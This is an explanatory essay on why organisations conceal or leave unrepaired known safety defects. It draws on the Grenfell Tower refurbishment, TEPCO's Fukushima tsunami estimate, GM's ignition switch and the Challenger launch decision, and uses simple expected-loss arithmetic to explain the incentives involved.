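The company's project manager may not know that the report exists, in which case someone needs to be assigned to search the files. Or the manager may have read it and assumed that it applied only to the old station. More searching won't help then, so the company should send the whole file to an engineer who can judge what matters. A manager may also understand the report and stay silent, as the Japanese power company TEPCO did with an estimate that a tsunami could swamp its Fukushima nuclear plant. That manager needs a reason to speak up. Worst of all, the manager may tell the designer that the last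 examination found nothing wrong, because the designer will then stop asking. These cases are hard to tell apart after an accident, since anyone who kept quiet on purpose has good reason to claim ignorance.

### Why silence can pay

Suppose a new vessel costs £60,000 and waiting for it costs another £20,000. Suppose also that the old vessel, used at full pressure, has a 1 in 600 chance of bursting each year, and that a burst would cost the company £5 million. Over 30 years, the expected loss is about £250,000, so the company should buy the new vessel. But over the three years before the manager changes jobs, the expected loss is only £25,000, and the £80,000 would come out of this year's budget. The manager gains by staying silent even though the company loses, and neither expected loss includes harm to the walkers on the footpath.

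Disclosure can also delay approval, because a regulator who learns of a problem may ask for new drawings. It can create liability too, because a letter that warns the designer will later prove that the company knew about the problem.

### A refurbishment short of money

On 14 June 2017 a fire that started in a fourth-floor kitchen spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 23-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium composite material (ACM) panels, which have a core between two thin sheets of aluminium. At Grenfell the core was polyethylene, a plastic that burns. The public inquiry's final report, the *Phase 2 Report* (2024), identifies these panels as the main cause of the fire's rapid spread.

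The client was the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which managed the local council's housing. According to Inside Housing's *KCTMO responsible for chronic and systemic safety failings before Grenfell fire*, the council funded the refurbishment, and the TMO managed it and signed the main contract.

The TMO began by avoiding an open competition for the architect. It capped the early fees at £174,000, below the threshold for one, and deferred the rest. It appointed Studio E, which was already working for the council on a nearby school and leisure centre but had never reclad a residential tower. A resident, Edward Daffarn, asked about this lack of experience at a meeting in May 2012. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no sign that the TMO answered him.

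In January 2013 Leadbitter, the builder then expected to do the work, estimated the cost at £12.6 million, but the TMO had only £8.5 million for construction. In April Artelia, the cost consultant, advised the TMO to stop, rethink the scheme and keep Leadbitter. The TMO and the council's housing director wanted a cheaper builder, so the TMO pressed Artelia to change its advice. The final version recommended a new competition for the work and replaced most of the criticism of the TMO with criticism of Leadbitter. An Artelia employee called an earlier revision "political lubrication". Peter Maddison, the TMO director in charge, used the new advice to win the board's approval.

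The board was supposed to make the client's decisions, but its own staff had arranged for it to receive a doctored report on the project. If a designer had asked about the project's problems, the board would have answered honestly but relied on that report.

### The "offline" meeting

Three builders submitted bids in February 2014. The lowest, from Rydon, still exceeded the budget. The TMO's solicitors had advised that it could not negotiate with individual bidders before awarding the contract. Maddison nevertheless telephoned Rydon's chief executive on 10 March to say that Rydon was in first place, and three days later the TMO asked Rydon to find about £800,000 in savings.

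Rydon had just discovered that it had underpriced its bid by about £212,000, so it needed to save more than £1 million. Its refurbishment director, Stephen Blake, had not checked whether the TMO's reduction was possible when he replied, within about five hours, that he saw no reason why the TMO could not have it.

The two sides met on 18 March without the TMO's professional advisers. Maddison called the meeting an "offline conversation". David Gibson, the TMO's head of capital investment, conceded to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that nobody kept a record because the TMO wanted a secret understanding. On the day of the meeting, Rydon received a letter naming it as the preferred bidder.

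The TMO was in a difficult position because a new competition would have delayed work that residents had been waiting for, and might not have produced a lower price. But the TMO apparently never considered asking the council for more money to meet Rydon's price. The council had increased the budget from £6 million to £9.7 million the previous July, and it agreed to £10.3 million in July 2014 without apparent reluctance. The secret talks may therefore have been unnecessary.

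### From zinc to aluminium

Studio E had specified zinc panels and had asked bidders to price ACM as an alternative. Harley, the cladding subcontractor, told Rydon how much each alternative would save. Rydon then gave the TMO lower figures:

| Cladding | Saving Harley offered Rydon | Saving Rydon showed the TMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc, cassette | £157,385 | £100,406 | £56,979 |
| Zinc, riveted | £279,764 | £202,372 | £77,392 |
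| ACM, cassette | £419,627 | £293,368 | £126,259 |
| ACM, riveted | £576,973 | £376,175 | £200,798 |

Rydon could keep the difference, which on riveted ACM would have covered almost all of its £212,000 mistake. Blake conceded that Rydon had seen the change of panel as a chance to make extra profit. The TMO therefore took Rydon's advice on cladding without knowing that Rydon had a financial interest in the choice.

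The council's planners, who had to approve the panels' appearance, insisted on cassettes, which are panels folded into trays so that no rivets show. In May 2014 Rydon's contracts manager, Simon Lawrence, asked the TMO whether it would be a risk even to show the planners the cassette version, which would save less money than riveted panels. Nobody in these discussions seems to have known that the fixing method could affect how the panels burned.

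Rydon showed the TMO a saving on cassettes of about 3 percent of the £9.7 million budget. At £2 million a life, 72 deaths represent a loss of £144 million. The change would therefore have failed an ordinary cost-benefit analysis if it added more than about 1 in 500 to the chance of such a fire over the building's life. Building regulations did not allow such a trade anyway, because they required the external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The people choosing the panels could not have made this comparison, because they discussed cost and appearance and never asked how the panels would react to fire.

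### Who knew that the panels would burn?

The TMO probably did not know, since the Grenfell Tower Inquiry accepted Maddison's evidence that it had understood ACM to comply with the regulations. But it passed up several chances to find out. Artelia offered to provide a client design adviser, who would have checked the contractor's drawings. The TMO turned down the offer and took on the role itself, although nobody there had worked on recladding a residential tower. It also failed to notice that the draft fire safety strategy from Exova, its fire engineer, gave only provisional advice on the external wall.

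The TMO came closest in November 2014, when its project manager, Claire Williams, emailed Lawrence to ask how fire-retardant the cladding was. She mentioned an earlier fire at Lakanal House, another London block. There is no record of a reply, and she did not pursue the question. Williams and Gibson later said that Lawrence had assured them at a meeting that the cladding would not burn. The inquiry did not find their account reliable, because no minutes recorded the assurance and Artelia's representative, who chaired the meetings, did not remember it.

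Exova is the clearest example of a specialist working without essential information. The TMO kept paying it for occasional advice but never settled what its job was after Rydon took over. On 31 March 2015, six months after the council formally approved ACM, Exova's Terence Ashton still thought the panels would be zinc. The inquiry believes he knew ACM would burn. A one-line email about the change might have exposed the danger, although Exova had also neglected to finish its own strategy.

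Ashton told Neil Crawford of Studio E that he doubted a fire barrier in the wall would stay in place once flames outside had made the zinc cladding fail. Crawford replied that "metal cladding always burns and falls off" and passed Ashton's opinion on to Lawrence, who answered, "Excellent. That looks positive." They were considering whether the wall needed a particular barrier, and nobody asked whether it should have cladding that burned.

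Harley and Rydon had also seen what fire did to ACM. In 2012 their employees inspected Taplow House, a tower the two companies had clad in it, after a fire melted and warped the panels. Barriers around the windows had kept the fire from spreading further, which may have reassured them. In March 2015 Daniel Anketell-Jones of Harley wrote to a colleague, "as we all know; the ACM will be gone rather quickly in a fire!"

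Anketell-Jones said he had only meant that aluminium melts, but the inquiry was satisfied that he knew ACM was combustible. Other evidence suggests that Harley knew more than it admitted. In October 2014 Anketell-Jones attended a meeting of a cladding industry body where a presentation covered cladding fires abroad. The next day his brother, also an engineer at Harley, emailed the manufacturer to ask about panels with a fire-resistant core. The police gave the inquiry that email in 2022, after its hearings had ended.

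Sometimes the documents were supplied but not read closely, which shows that a client can meet a duty to hand over information and still leave everyone uninformed. In April 2014 the manufacturer's salesperson sent Harley the panels' technical certificate, and Harley passed it to Rydon, which sent it to Studio E the same day. The certificate made clear that a fire-retardant version existed, and only that version had passed both of the fire tests it cited. Studio E's lead architect never read the section on fire, and Lawrence paid it no attention. The council's building control officer, whose department had to approve the work, did not look beyond the first page.

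### What the TMO's board did not hear

The TMO's senior managers had also kept fire safety problems from the board before the refurbishment began. Building's *KCTMO responsible for ‘systemic failings’ in fire safety management, Grenfell Inquiry finds* describes a 2009 report to the board that omitted 19 breaches of fire safety law a consultant had identified. The inquiry concluded that the chief executive, Robert Black, and his team had "failed to make even the most basic disclosure to the board".

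Inside Housing's *A culture of concealment that started at the top* explains that the council set the TMO's budget and monitored its work through a scrutiny committee. Such a committee depends heavily on what the organisation reports. If managers leave out 19 breaches, nobody will ask about the cost of correcting them, and the budget will look more adequate than it is. The TMO's health and safety manager also reported to the finance director. That need not cause harm, but it meant requests for safety spending went first to the person responsible for limiting spending.

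### What the manufacturers concealed

The manufacturers withheld information that the client could not have found in its own files. Arconic, which made the ACM panels, had test results by 2005 showing that the panels burned far more dangerously as cassettes than when riveted. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this from the market. A client who studied the certificate could have learned that a safer core was available, but not how badly cassettes performed. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, got a wall containing its product through a fire test in 2014 by adding fire-resistant boards, then did not mention the boards in its marketing.

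Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* reproduces a statement in which Arconic acknowledged its role as one of the suppliers and said it had cooperated fully with the inquiry.

The manufacturers' conduct does not excuse the designers. The certificate's wording should have led them to ask about the core, and Celotex's insulation did not meet the official guidance on combustible materials in tall buildings. But such conduct by manufacturers limits what a careful client can achieve. The water company can look up an old examination report, but it cannot easily discover that a valve maker has hidden a failed test.

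### Responsibility and possible charges

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry placed the main responsibility on those who designed, built and approved the refurbishment and on some of those who made and sold the materials. It gave the TMO a share of the blame. Rydon's contract made it responsible to the TMO for the whole design, including Studio E's earlier work, although Lawrence seemed not to realise this. The inquiry's press release says that all the deaths were avoidable and names the government and the council among those who failed the residents over a number of years.

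Most of the companies thought fire safety was somebody else's job. Studio E's lead architect believed Rydon had taken over responsibility for checking the materials. Harley assumed Studio E was checking its drawings and building control would catch any mistakes. Building control trusted the certificate, and the TMO trusted its advisers. Adding another adviser to such a project will achieve little unless the contracts specify who must check the wall's fire performance and who must see the result.

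On 30 September 2026, London's Metropolitan Police said it had sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 companies and organisations from its criminal investigation into the Grenfell fire, according to The Standard's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell* reports that the organisations include the council and the housing ministry, but that the ministry is immune from prosecution.

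Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges before the tenth anniversary of the Grenfell Tower fire on 14 June 2027. Grenfell United, a group that represents some of the bereaved and survivors, told LBC that families had "waited long enough". A manager deciding whether to disclose a problem is unlikely to worry much about a penalty that may come ten years after an accident.

### The duty to tell

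Britain's 2007 construction regulations required the TMO, as the client at Grenfell, to take reasonable steps to ensure that its designers and contractors were competent and that the project had enough time and resources. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence that the TMO knew of this obligation.

The current regulations replaced the earlier ones in April 2015, during the Grenfell refurbishment. They require clients to share any information they could reasonably obtain, so the water company could not use a misfiled report as an excuse. At Grenfell, such a duty would have helped most by requiring the client to tell Exova about the change to ACM. It would have helped less with Harley, Rydon and Arconic, which knew things about the panels that the client did not.

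The Building Safety Act 2022 requires a national regulator to approve major work on tall residential buildings in England before it starts and again once it is finished. This separates approval from funding, whereas at Grenfell the council that paid for the refurbishment also employed the building control officer. The regulator must also approve major changes during construction, so a contractor could no longer replace zinc cladding with ACM halfway through without submitting the new design.

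But approval takes time, which can discourage a client from admitting that a design needs to change. Suppose a site with scaffolding in place costs £20,000 for each week it stands idle. Waiting 12 weeks for approval of a safer panel would cost £240,000, nearly as much as the TMO expected to save by choosing ACM cassettes. Waiting 36 weeks would cost £720,000. Faster approval therefore makes it cheaper for a client to disclose a change, provided the regulator still has time to review the application properly.

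## Why known defects are left unrepaired

An owner can know about a defect, tell the system's designers and the regulator, and still leave it unrepaired. The repair costs money this year, while the accident it would prevent probably won't happen this year, and the owner can reconsider the repair next year.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a repair costs $100 million and the owner pays 7 percent a year for its capital, in interest to lenders and returns to investors. Each year of delay saves the owner $7 million. Suppose the defect also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $10 billion. Each year of delay then costs $10 million in expected losses, so the owner should make the repair now.

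More generally, waiting pays if

r × C > p × L

where *C* is the cost of the repair, *r* the cost of capital, *p* the yearly chance of an accident and *L* the loss. (This assumes that the repair removes the whole risk and will cost the same later.)

The owner may not have to pay for the whole loss, because a company cannot pay more than it has and the law sometimes caps its liability. If this owner would pay only $1 billion and leave the rest to its neighbours and the government, it will count the cost of delay as $1 million a year and put off the repair. An owner that would pay for the whole loss will also put off the repair if it believes the chance of an accident is only 1 in 10,000.

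| Loss the owner counts | Yearly chance it assumes | Cost of a year's delay | Saving from a year's delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $7 million | Repair |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $7 million | Wait |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $7 million | Wait |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $7 million | Repair |

The comparison comes out the same every year unless one of the figures changes, so a delay meant to last one year can easily last ten. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, about 99 in 100 owners who wait ten years will have no accident. They will have saved money and may take the outcome as proof that they were right about the risk.

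An owner who is uncertain about *p* may also wait for a study, which can be sensible. Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 500 and the other half think it cannot happen, for an average of 1 in 1,000. Waiting a year for a study that settles the question would cost $10 million in expected losses, but would have a 50% chance of sparing the owner a $100 million repair. If the average is still 1 in 1,000 but the study has only a 1 in 50 chance of showing that the repair is unnecessary, that chance is worth $2 million. The delay itself saves nearly $7 million, so the combined benefit is less than the $10 million in expected losses.

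For an owner that would pay only a tenth of the loss, the delay for the study costs $1 million and saves $7 million, so the owner gains even if the result is certain in advance. A request for more research is therefore poor evidence that an owner has real doubts. Setting a deadline and taking cheap precautions in the meantime would be better evidence.

### TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, the ground around the first four reactors was about 10 metres above sea level. A higher tsunami would flood the buildings and cut off the electricity needed to cool the reactors. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a commission's ten-year review of the accident, calls this height a "cliff edge" because damage to the reactor core was almost certain once the water rose above it.

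In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a magnitude-8 earthquake of the kind that causes large tsunamis could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Earlier that year, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method for estimating tsunami heights, and TEPCO had used it assuming that no such earthquake would happen there. In 2006 the regulator asked power companies to check their plants against new seismic guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they could not ignore the government's assessment, and in spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres.

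The Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment in a shareholder lawsuit, published by Courts of Japan, describes how the engineers presented this figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, on 10 June 2008. They told him that a wall alone would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out, on ground already 10 metres up. With an offshore breakwater, the wall could be about 3 metres high. Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and protecting equipment.

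On 31 July he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the government's assessment. TEPCO would keep its existing design height of less than 6 metres until the society reported. Toshiaki Sakai, who managed the tsunami engineers, saw this as "buying time". One of his engineers, Toshimichi Kaneto, later testified that he was fairly sure the study would still find that a large tsunami was possible. If he was right, the study was unlikely to save TEPCO the cost of protection.

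The study also delayed other work. In July 2009 Sakai asked the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment about possible tsunami measures. The manager asked whether Sakai could take a problem with an "undetermined tsunami water level" to manufacturers who were already busy. Sakai had to agree, because his own group could not determine the level while the society was studying it. The height of a wall depends on the water level, but a spare pump motor or a portable generator on higher ground would have been useful at almost any level.

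TEPCO's June 2008 briefing paper listed presenting the estimate to outside experts as a risk. The company's interim report to the regulator that March had mentioned the government's assessment only in connection with ground shaking, and had concluded that the effect on the site would be small.

The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, found that Japan did not require plants to reassess such hazards during their lifetime. The regulator also did not require TEPCO to act promptly on the higher estimates, according to a press account of the agency's findings reproduced by ICSF. In February 2011 an official at the regulator warned TEPCO that the regulator might issue instructions, depending on what a new edition of the government's assessment said. On 3 March TEPCO asked the officials drafting that edition to change its wording on past tsunamis, and by 8 March they had added a sentence about insufficient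 data. Okuyama considers this interference in a scientific matter, while TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to reflect the state of knowledge correctly.

On 11 March a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, and three reactors melted down. The flood levels were similar to those TEPCO had calculated. According to the IAEA, the company was still evaluating the hazard and had taken no additional protective measures.

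### What protection would have cost

Another company had already shown that partial protection could be cheap. Between December 2008 and September 2009, Japan Atomic Power fitted watertight doors and other barriers to buildings at its Tokai Daini plant for ¥33 million. It had estimated that such work at three of its plants would cost ¥186 million. Okuyama reports that TEPCO's staff had listed better seals and spare pump motors as possible measures in February 2008, for a meeting that the company's president attended.

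At a meeting with other nuclear operators in July 2008, TEPCO's engineers put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at about 1 in 100,000. By the end of 2010 they may have thought it was only slightly below 1 in 10,000. For the loss, a fair figure is the ¥13.3 trillion (about $90 billion) that a court later attributed to the accident, although nobody could have known it in 2008. With the 7 percent cost of capital from the earlier example, the arithmetic of delay gives these results:

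| Yearly chance of water above 10 metres | Expected loss a year | Most that full protection is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | ¥133 million | ¥1.9 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | ¥1.33 billion | ¥19 billion |

A wall and breakwater costing, say, ¥50 billion would have failed this test at either probability. Watertight works would have done much better, even if protecting Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors had cost ten times Japan Atomic Power's estimate, or ¥1.86 billion. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the works would have just about paid for themselves if they worked perfectly. At 1 in 10,000, they would have been worth buying even if they prevented only one such accident in ten.

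TEPCO's published figures would have given a very different answer because they left out earthquakes and tsunamis. The company estimated the chance of a reactor containment failure at between 1 and 1.5 in 100 million a year. At the lower figure, the expected loss would have been about ¥133,000 a year, which would justify very little spending on protection.

Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable for damage even when they are not at fault, so TEPCO had more reason than most owners to consider all the damage an accident could cause. But Hamabe points out in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without massive taxpayer support. An owner that would go bankrupt without such support has less to lose from an accident than the public does.

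Judges disagree about whether protective measures would have prevented the Fukushima Daiichi accident. In 2017 a court in Maebashi found that raising the air intakes, or putting emergency generators and switchgear on higher ground, would have prevented it. Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021) reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned the part of the ruling that held the state liable. The High Court reasoned that the actual tsunami was so different from the one TEPCO had calculated that neither a seawall nor watertight works would have prevented the accident. In another case, Tokyo High Court (2024) likewise held that regulatory action could not be shown to have been capable of preventing the accident.

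This objection is strongest against the wall. The calculation gave 15.7 metres on the south side of the site but only 9.3 metres directly in front of the first four reactors, which is lower than the ground there. A wall designed to match the calculation might have left the front of the reactors open. Generators on higher ground depend much less on predicting where the water will come from.

### Was the estimate too uncertain to act on?

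TEPCO's managers had good reasons to doubt the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. Before the government published the underlying assessment in 2002, disaster-prevention officials in the Cabinet Office objected that it rested on very little data and called for careful discussion before anyone spent heavily in response. The research body that produced the assessment added a warning about errors, and in 2003 it rated its own conclusions on the location and probability of such an earthquake C on a scale from A to D.

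The experts were divided too. In a 2004 survey, the seismologists gave an average weight of 60 percent to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40 percent to the view that it could not happen off Fukushima. Another power company, Tohoku Electric, was inclined not to plan for it. Even Sakai told Muto that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, though he added that such an earthquake could not be ruled out scientifically and that the regulator's reviewers would expect TEPCO to include it.

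Opinion was split 60 to 40, so a study could reasonably have changed the decision and was worth requesting. Doing nothing else while waiting is harder to justify. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing several reactors was enough to justify pricing doors and generators, even if TEPCO's calculation was a poor basis for building an enormous wall.

Prosecutors declined to bring criminal negligence charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to prosecute three former executives, including Muto, over deaths that included those of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. A district court acquitted them in 2019 because it doubted that the 2002 assessment was reliable, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* by CNIC, an anti-nuclear group. The Tokyo High Court (2023) dismissed the appeals. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and one other defendant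 in March 2025, after the third had died. Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considers this the natural outcome under Japanese case law on criminal negligence.

The shareholders' civil lawsuit went further. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.321 trillion, finding that prompt orders from them would very probably have prevented the accident (Courts of Japan, 2022). It did not hold a fifth executive liable, because his failure to act dated only from about July 2010 and the court was not convinced that orders given that late would have come in time to prevent the accident.

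The Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025. AP (2025) reports that the court did not regard the 2002 assessment as "pressing data" requiring immediate action, and found it understandable that the executives had felt no urgency. The court also gave weight to TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, since its two Fukushima plants met about 23 percent of demand in its area in 2008. That duty is a serious argument against shutting down a plant on weak evidence, but fitting watertight doors would hardly have threatened the power supply.

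A lawyer for the shareholders told AP that nobody could be held liable under this reasoning, because earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict. Hamabe also prefers the district court's approach, and warns that directors may conclude they will never have to answer for neglecting such risks. But he notes that the High Court did not rule out holding current directors liable if a similar accident happened again. The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court.

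Japan's parliamentary commission was harsher in 2012, concluding that the accident was clearly "manmade" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, as reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*. Its chairman wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", according to IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. These findings do not contradict the acquittals, because the commission was judging how organisations had behaved, not whether particular people had committed a crime.

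If the true chance of such a flood was 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of one during the 31 months after Muto's decision was about 1 in 4,000. TEPCO may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was more likely too low. Japanese scientists had not thought it credible that a magnitude 9.0 earthquake could occur off Fukushima.

### A stalling car as an inconvenience

TEPCO's managers knew that they were discussing a nuclear accident. Engineers at General Motors (GM), however, left a deadly defect unrepaired for years because they had failed to classify it as a safety problem.

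The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM eventually recalled 2.6 million cars and linked the switch to at least 13 deaths, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

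GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than ten years, and his team interviewed over 230 witnesses. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that GM's engineers had known about the stalling from the start of production but did not consider it a safety issue. The engineers who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key to "accessory" also switched off the airbags. GM Authority (2014) quotes his finding that staff treated the ignition switch as a "customer convenience" problem.

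Because of the label, GM's committees compared the price of the possible repairs with the annoyance of a stalled car when they debated whether any repair was cost-effective. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, the 13 deaths alone would have justified spending about $45 on each recalled car. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the investigation had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to Automotive World. That may be true of the employees' intentions, since they did not think safety was at stake.

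Critics doubt that GM's mistake was so innocent. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of leaving out documents showing that senior GM managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* cites a 1976 case that GM lost, in which a judge held that a fault that stopped a car from running was an obvious safety hazard. According to Time, all manufacturers together issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling between 1966 and 2013. Even an engineer who knew nothing about the airbags could have seen the danger of losing power steering and brakes on a busy road. GM as a company therefore had less excuse than the engineers who misunderstood the airbags.

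The switch stayed mislabelled because responsibility was divided. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one of the committees that considered the switch included engineers from across the vehicle's systems, who were supposed to recognise when a fault in one part affected another. They still did not connect the fault with the airbags. Valukas described a "cabining of responsibility", in which everyone assumed that the problem belonged to someone else.

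A single engineer approved the original switch, although it was far below GM's own specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger version but kept the same part number. Investigators who later compared accident records could not understand why cars from the 2008 model year onwards did so much better with apparently identical switches. When GM's safety engineers asked him, he said he had never changed the switch.

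People outside GM connected the switch to the airbag failures much sooner. An investigator named Young examined a 2006 Cobalt crash that had killed two teenage girls, and found that the switch was in "accessory" and the airbags had not deployed. He also found a bulletin GM had sent dealers about the switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in its files in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch said they had read it.

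By 2011 GM's staff knew of a pattern of airbags failing to inflate and suspected the ignition switch. GM's outside lawyers warned that a court might award punitive damages because the company had left the problem alone for so long. That risk should have changed even a purely financial calculation, but the investigation dragged on. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and showed that they differed. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

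## How engineers' objections are overruled

GM's engineers did not realise how dangerous their ignition switch was. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the Space Shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, did recognise a danger the day before a launch, and the company advised NASA not to fly. A few hours later, Thiokol's managers reversed that advice. Challenger took off the next morning, 28 January 1986, and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

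The fullest record of the night before the launch is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which includes long passages of testimony. The witnesses already knew how the flight had ended, so their recollections of who had been worried deserve some caution.

### The recommendation and the reversal

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber rings (O-rings) in each joint to keep hot gas from leaking out. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint and opened a gap, which the first ring had to fill within a fraction of a second. Cold makes the rubber stiff and slow to fill the gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said using a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring was too slow, the second might not seal either, because the joint kept opening.

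On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch time. The coldest previous launch had been a year earlier, with the seals at about 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas had blown past a seal in each booster and turned the grease behind it "jet black". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues in Utah to recommend a launch temperature. He wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

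A telephone conference began at 8:45 that evening, with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch with the seals below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, said he could not recommend a launch either.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice not to launch, but he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the data. By his own account, he also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might ground the Shuttle until April. He doubted that anyone in Utah heard that remark.

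Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and Thiokol stayed off the line for about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and gave up when he saw he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. According to him, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

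Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision among themselves. The Online Ethics Center writes that Lund "voted to fly", but the commission describes a final management review without a formal vote. The managers reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst previous flight and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. But Marshall had officially stopped counting the second ring as a backup in December 1982.

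At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

Thiokol later calculated that the joint that leaked had been only 16°F, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology (1986). The supercold fuel in the tank next to it had drawn heat out of the metal overnight.

### Who has to prove what

Before a launch, NASA normally expected its contractors to show that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not, though he had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

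No Shuttle had flown with seals as cold as Challenger's would be, so nobody could prove that the launch was safe or that it was unsafe. The decision therefore depended on who had to supply the proof. Suppose that waiting for a warmer day would have cost $1 million and that losing a Shuttle and its crew would cost $3 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if the cold adds more than 1 in 3,000 to the chance of a disaster. If Thiokol has to show that the launch is safe, it needs good evidence that the added risk is smaller than that. If Thiokol has to show that the launch is unsafe, and NASA will accept only proof that the seals would fail, NASA will launch even at a risk of 1 in 10.

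Mulloy had some reason to object to a new rule, because a permanent 53°F limit could have grounded the Shuttle for much of the winter. Thiokol had also based its limit on the coldest flight so far, not on a temperature at which tests showed the seals failing. But NASA could have postponed this one launch and argued about a permanent limit afterwards.

The specification already had a temperature limit, but it did not help. While his colleagues conferred in Utah, McDonald reminded the NASA managers at the launch site that the motor was supposed to be qualified for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine". He argued that such a large mass of propellant insulates itself so well that hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. Like the pressure limit at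 the pump station, the temperature limit could not protect anyone until the specification stated where to measure it.

The burden of proof moved again the next morning, with a different contractor. Rockwell, which built the orbiter that carried the crew, warned that ice on the launch tower might damage it. Rockwell's head of engineering told NASA that damage was unlikely but that he could not prove the launch was safe, which was "normally" what NASA asked of the company. The commission found that NASA again appeared to be asking for proof of danger. Since this happened twice in about twelve hours, it was probably more than the product of one heated telephone call. (In 2024 NASA put the burden back on its supplier when it declined to bring a crew home in Boeing's Starliner.)

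### The flights missing from the comparison

Thiokol's case relied heavily on the flight at 53°F. Someone on the call objected that gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, but had no further data. NASA officials later explained that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

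A comparison of damaged flights cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely. For that, an analyst also needs the flights that came back without damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers had considered only the flights with damaged seals, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F without any obvious pattern. Adding the other flights changes the picture:

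| Seal temperature at launch | Flights with seal damage | Flights without | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

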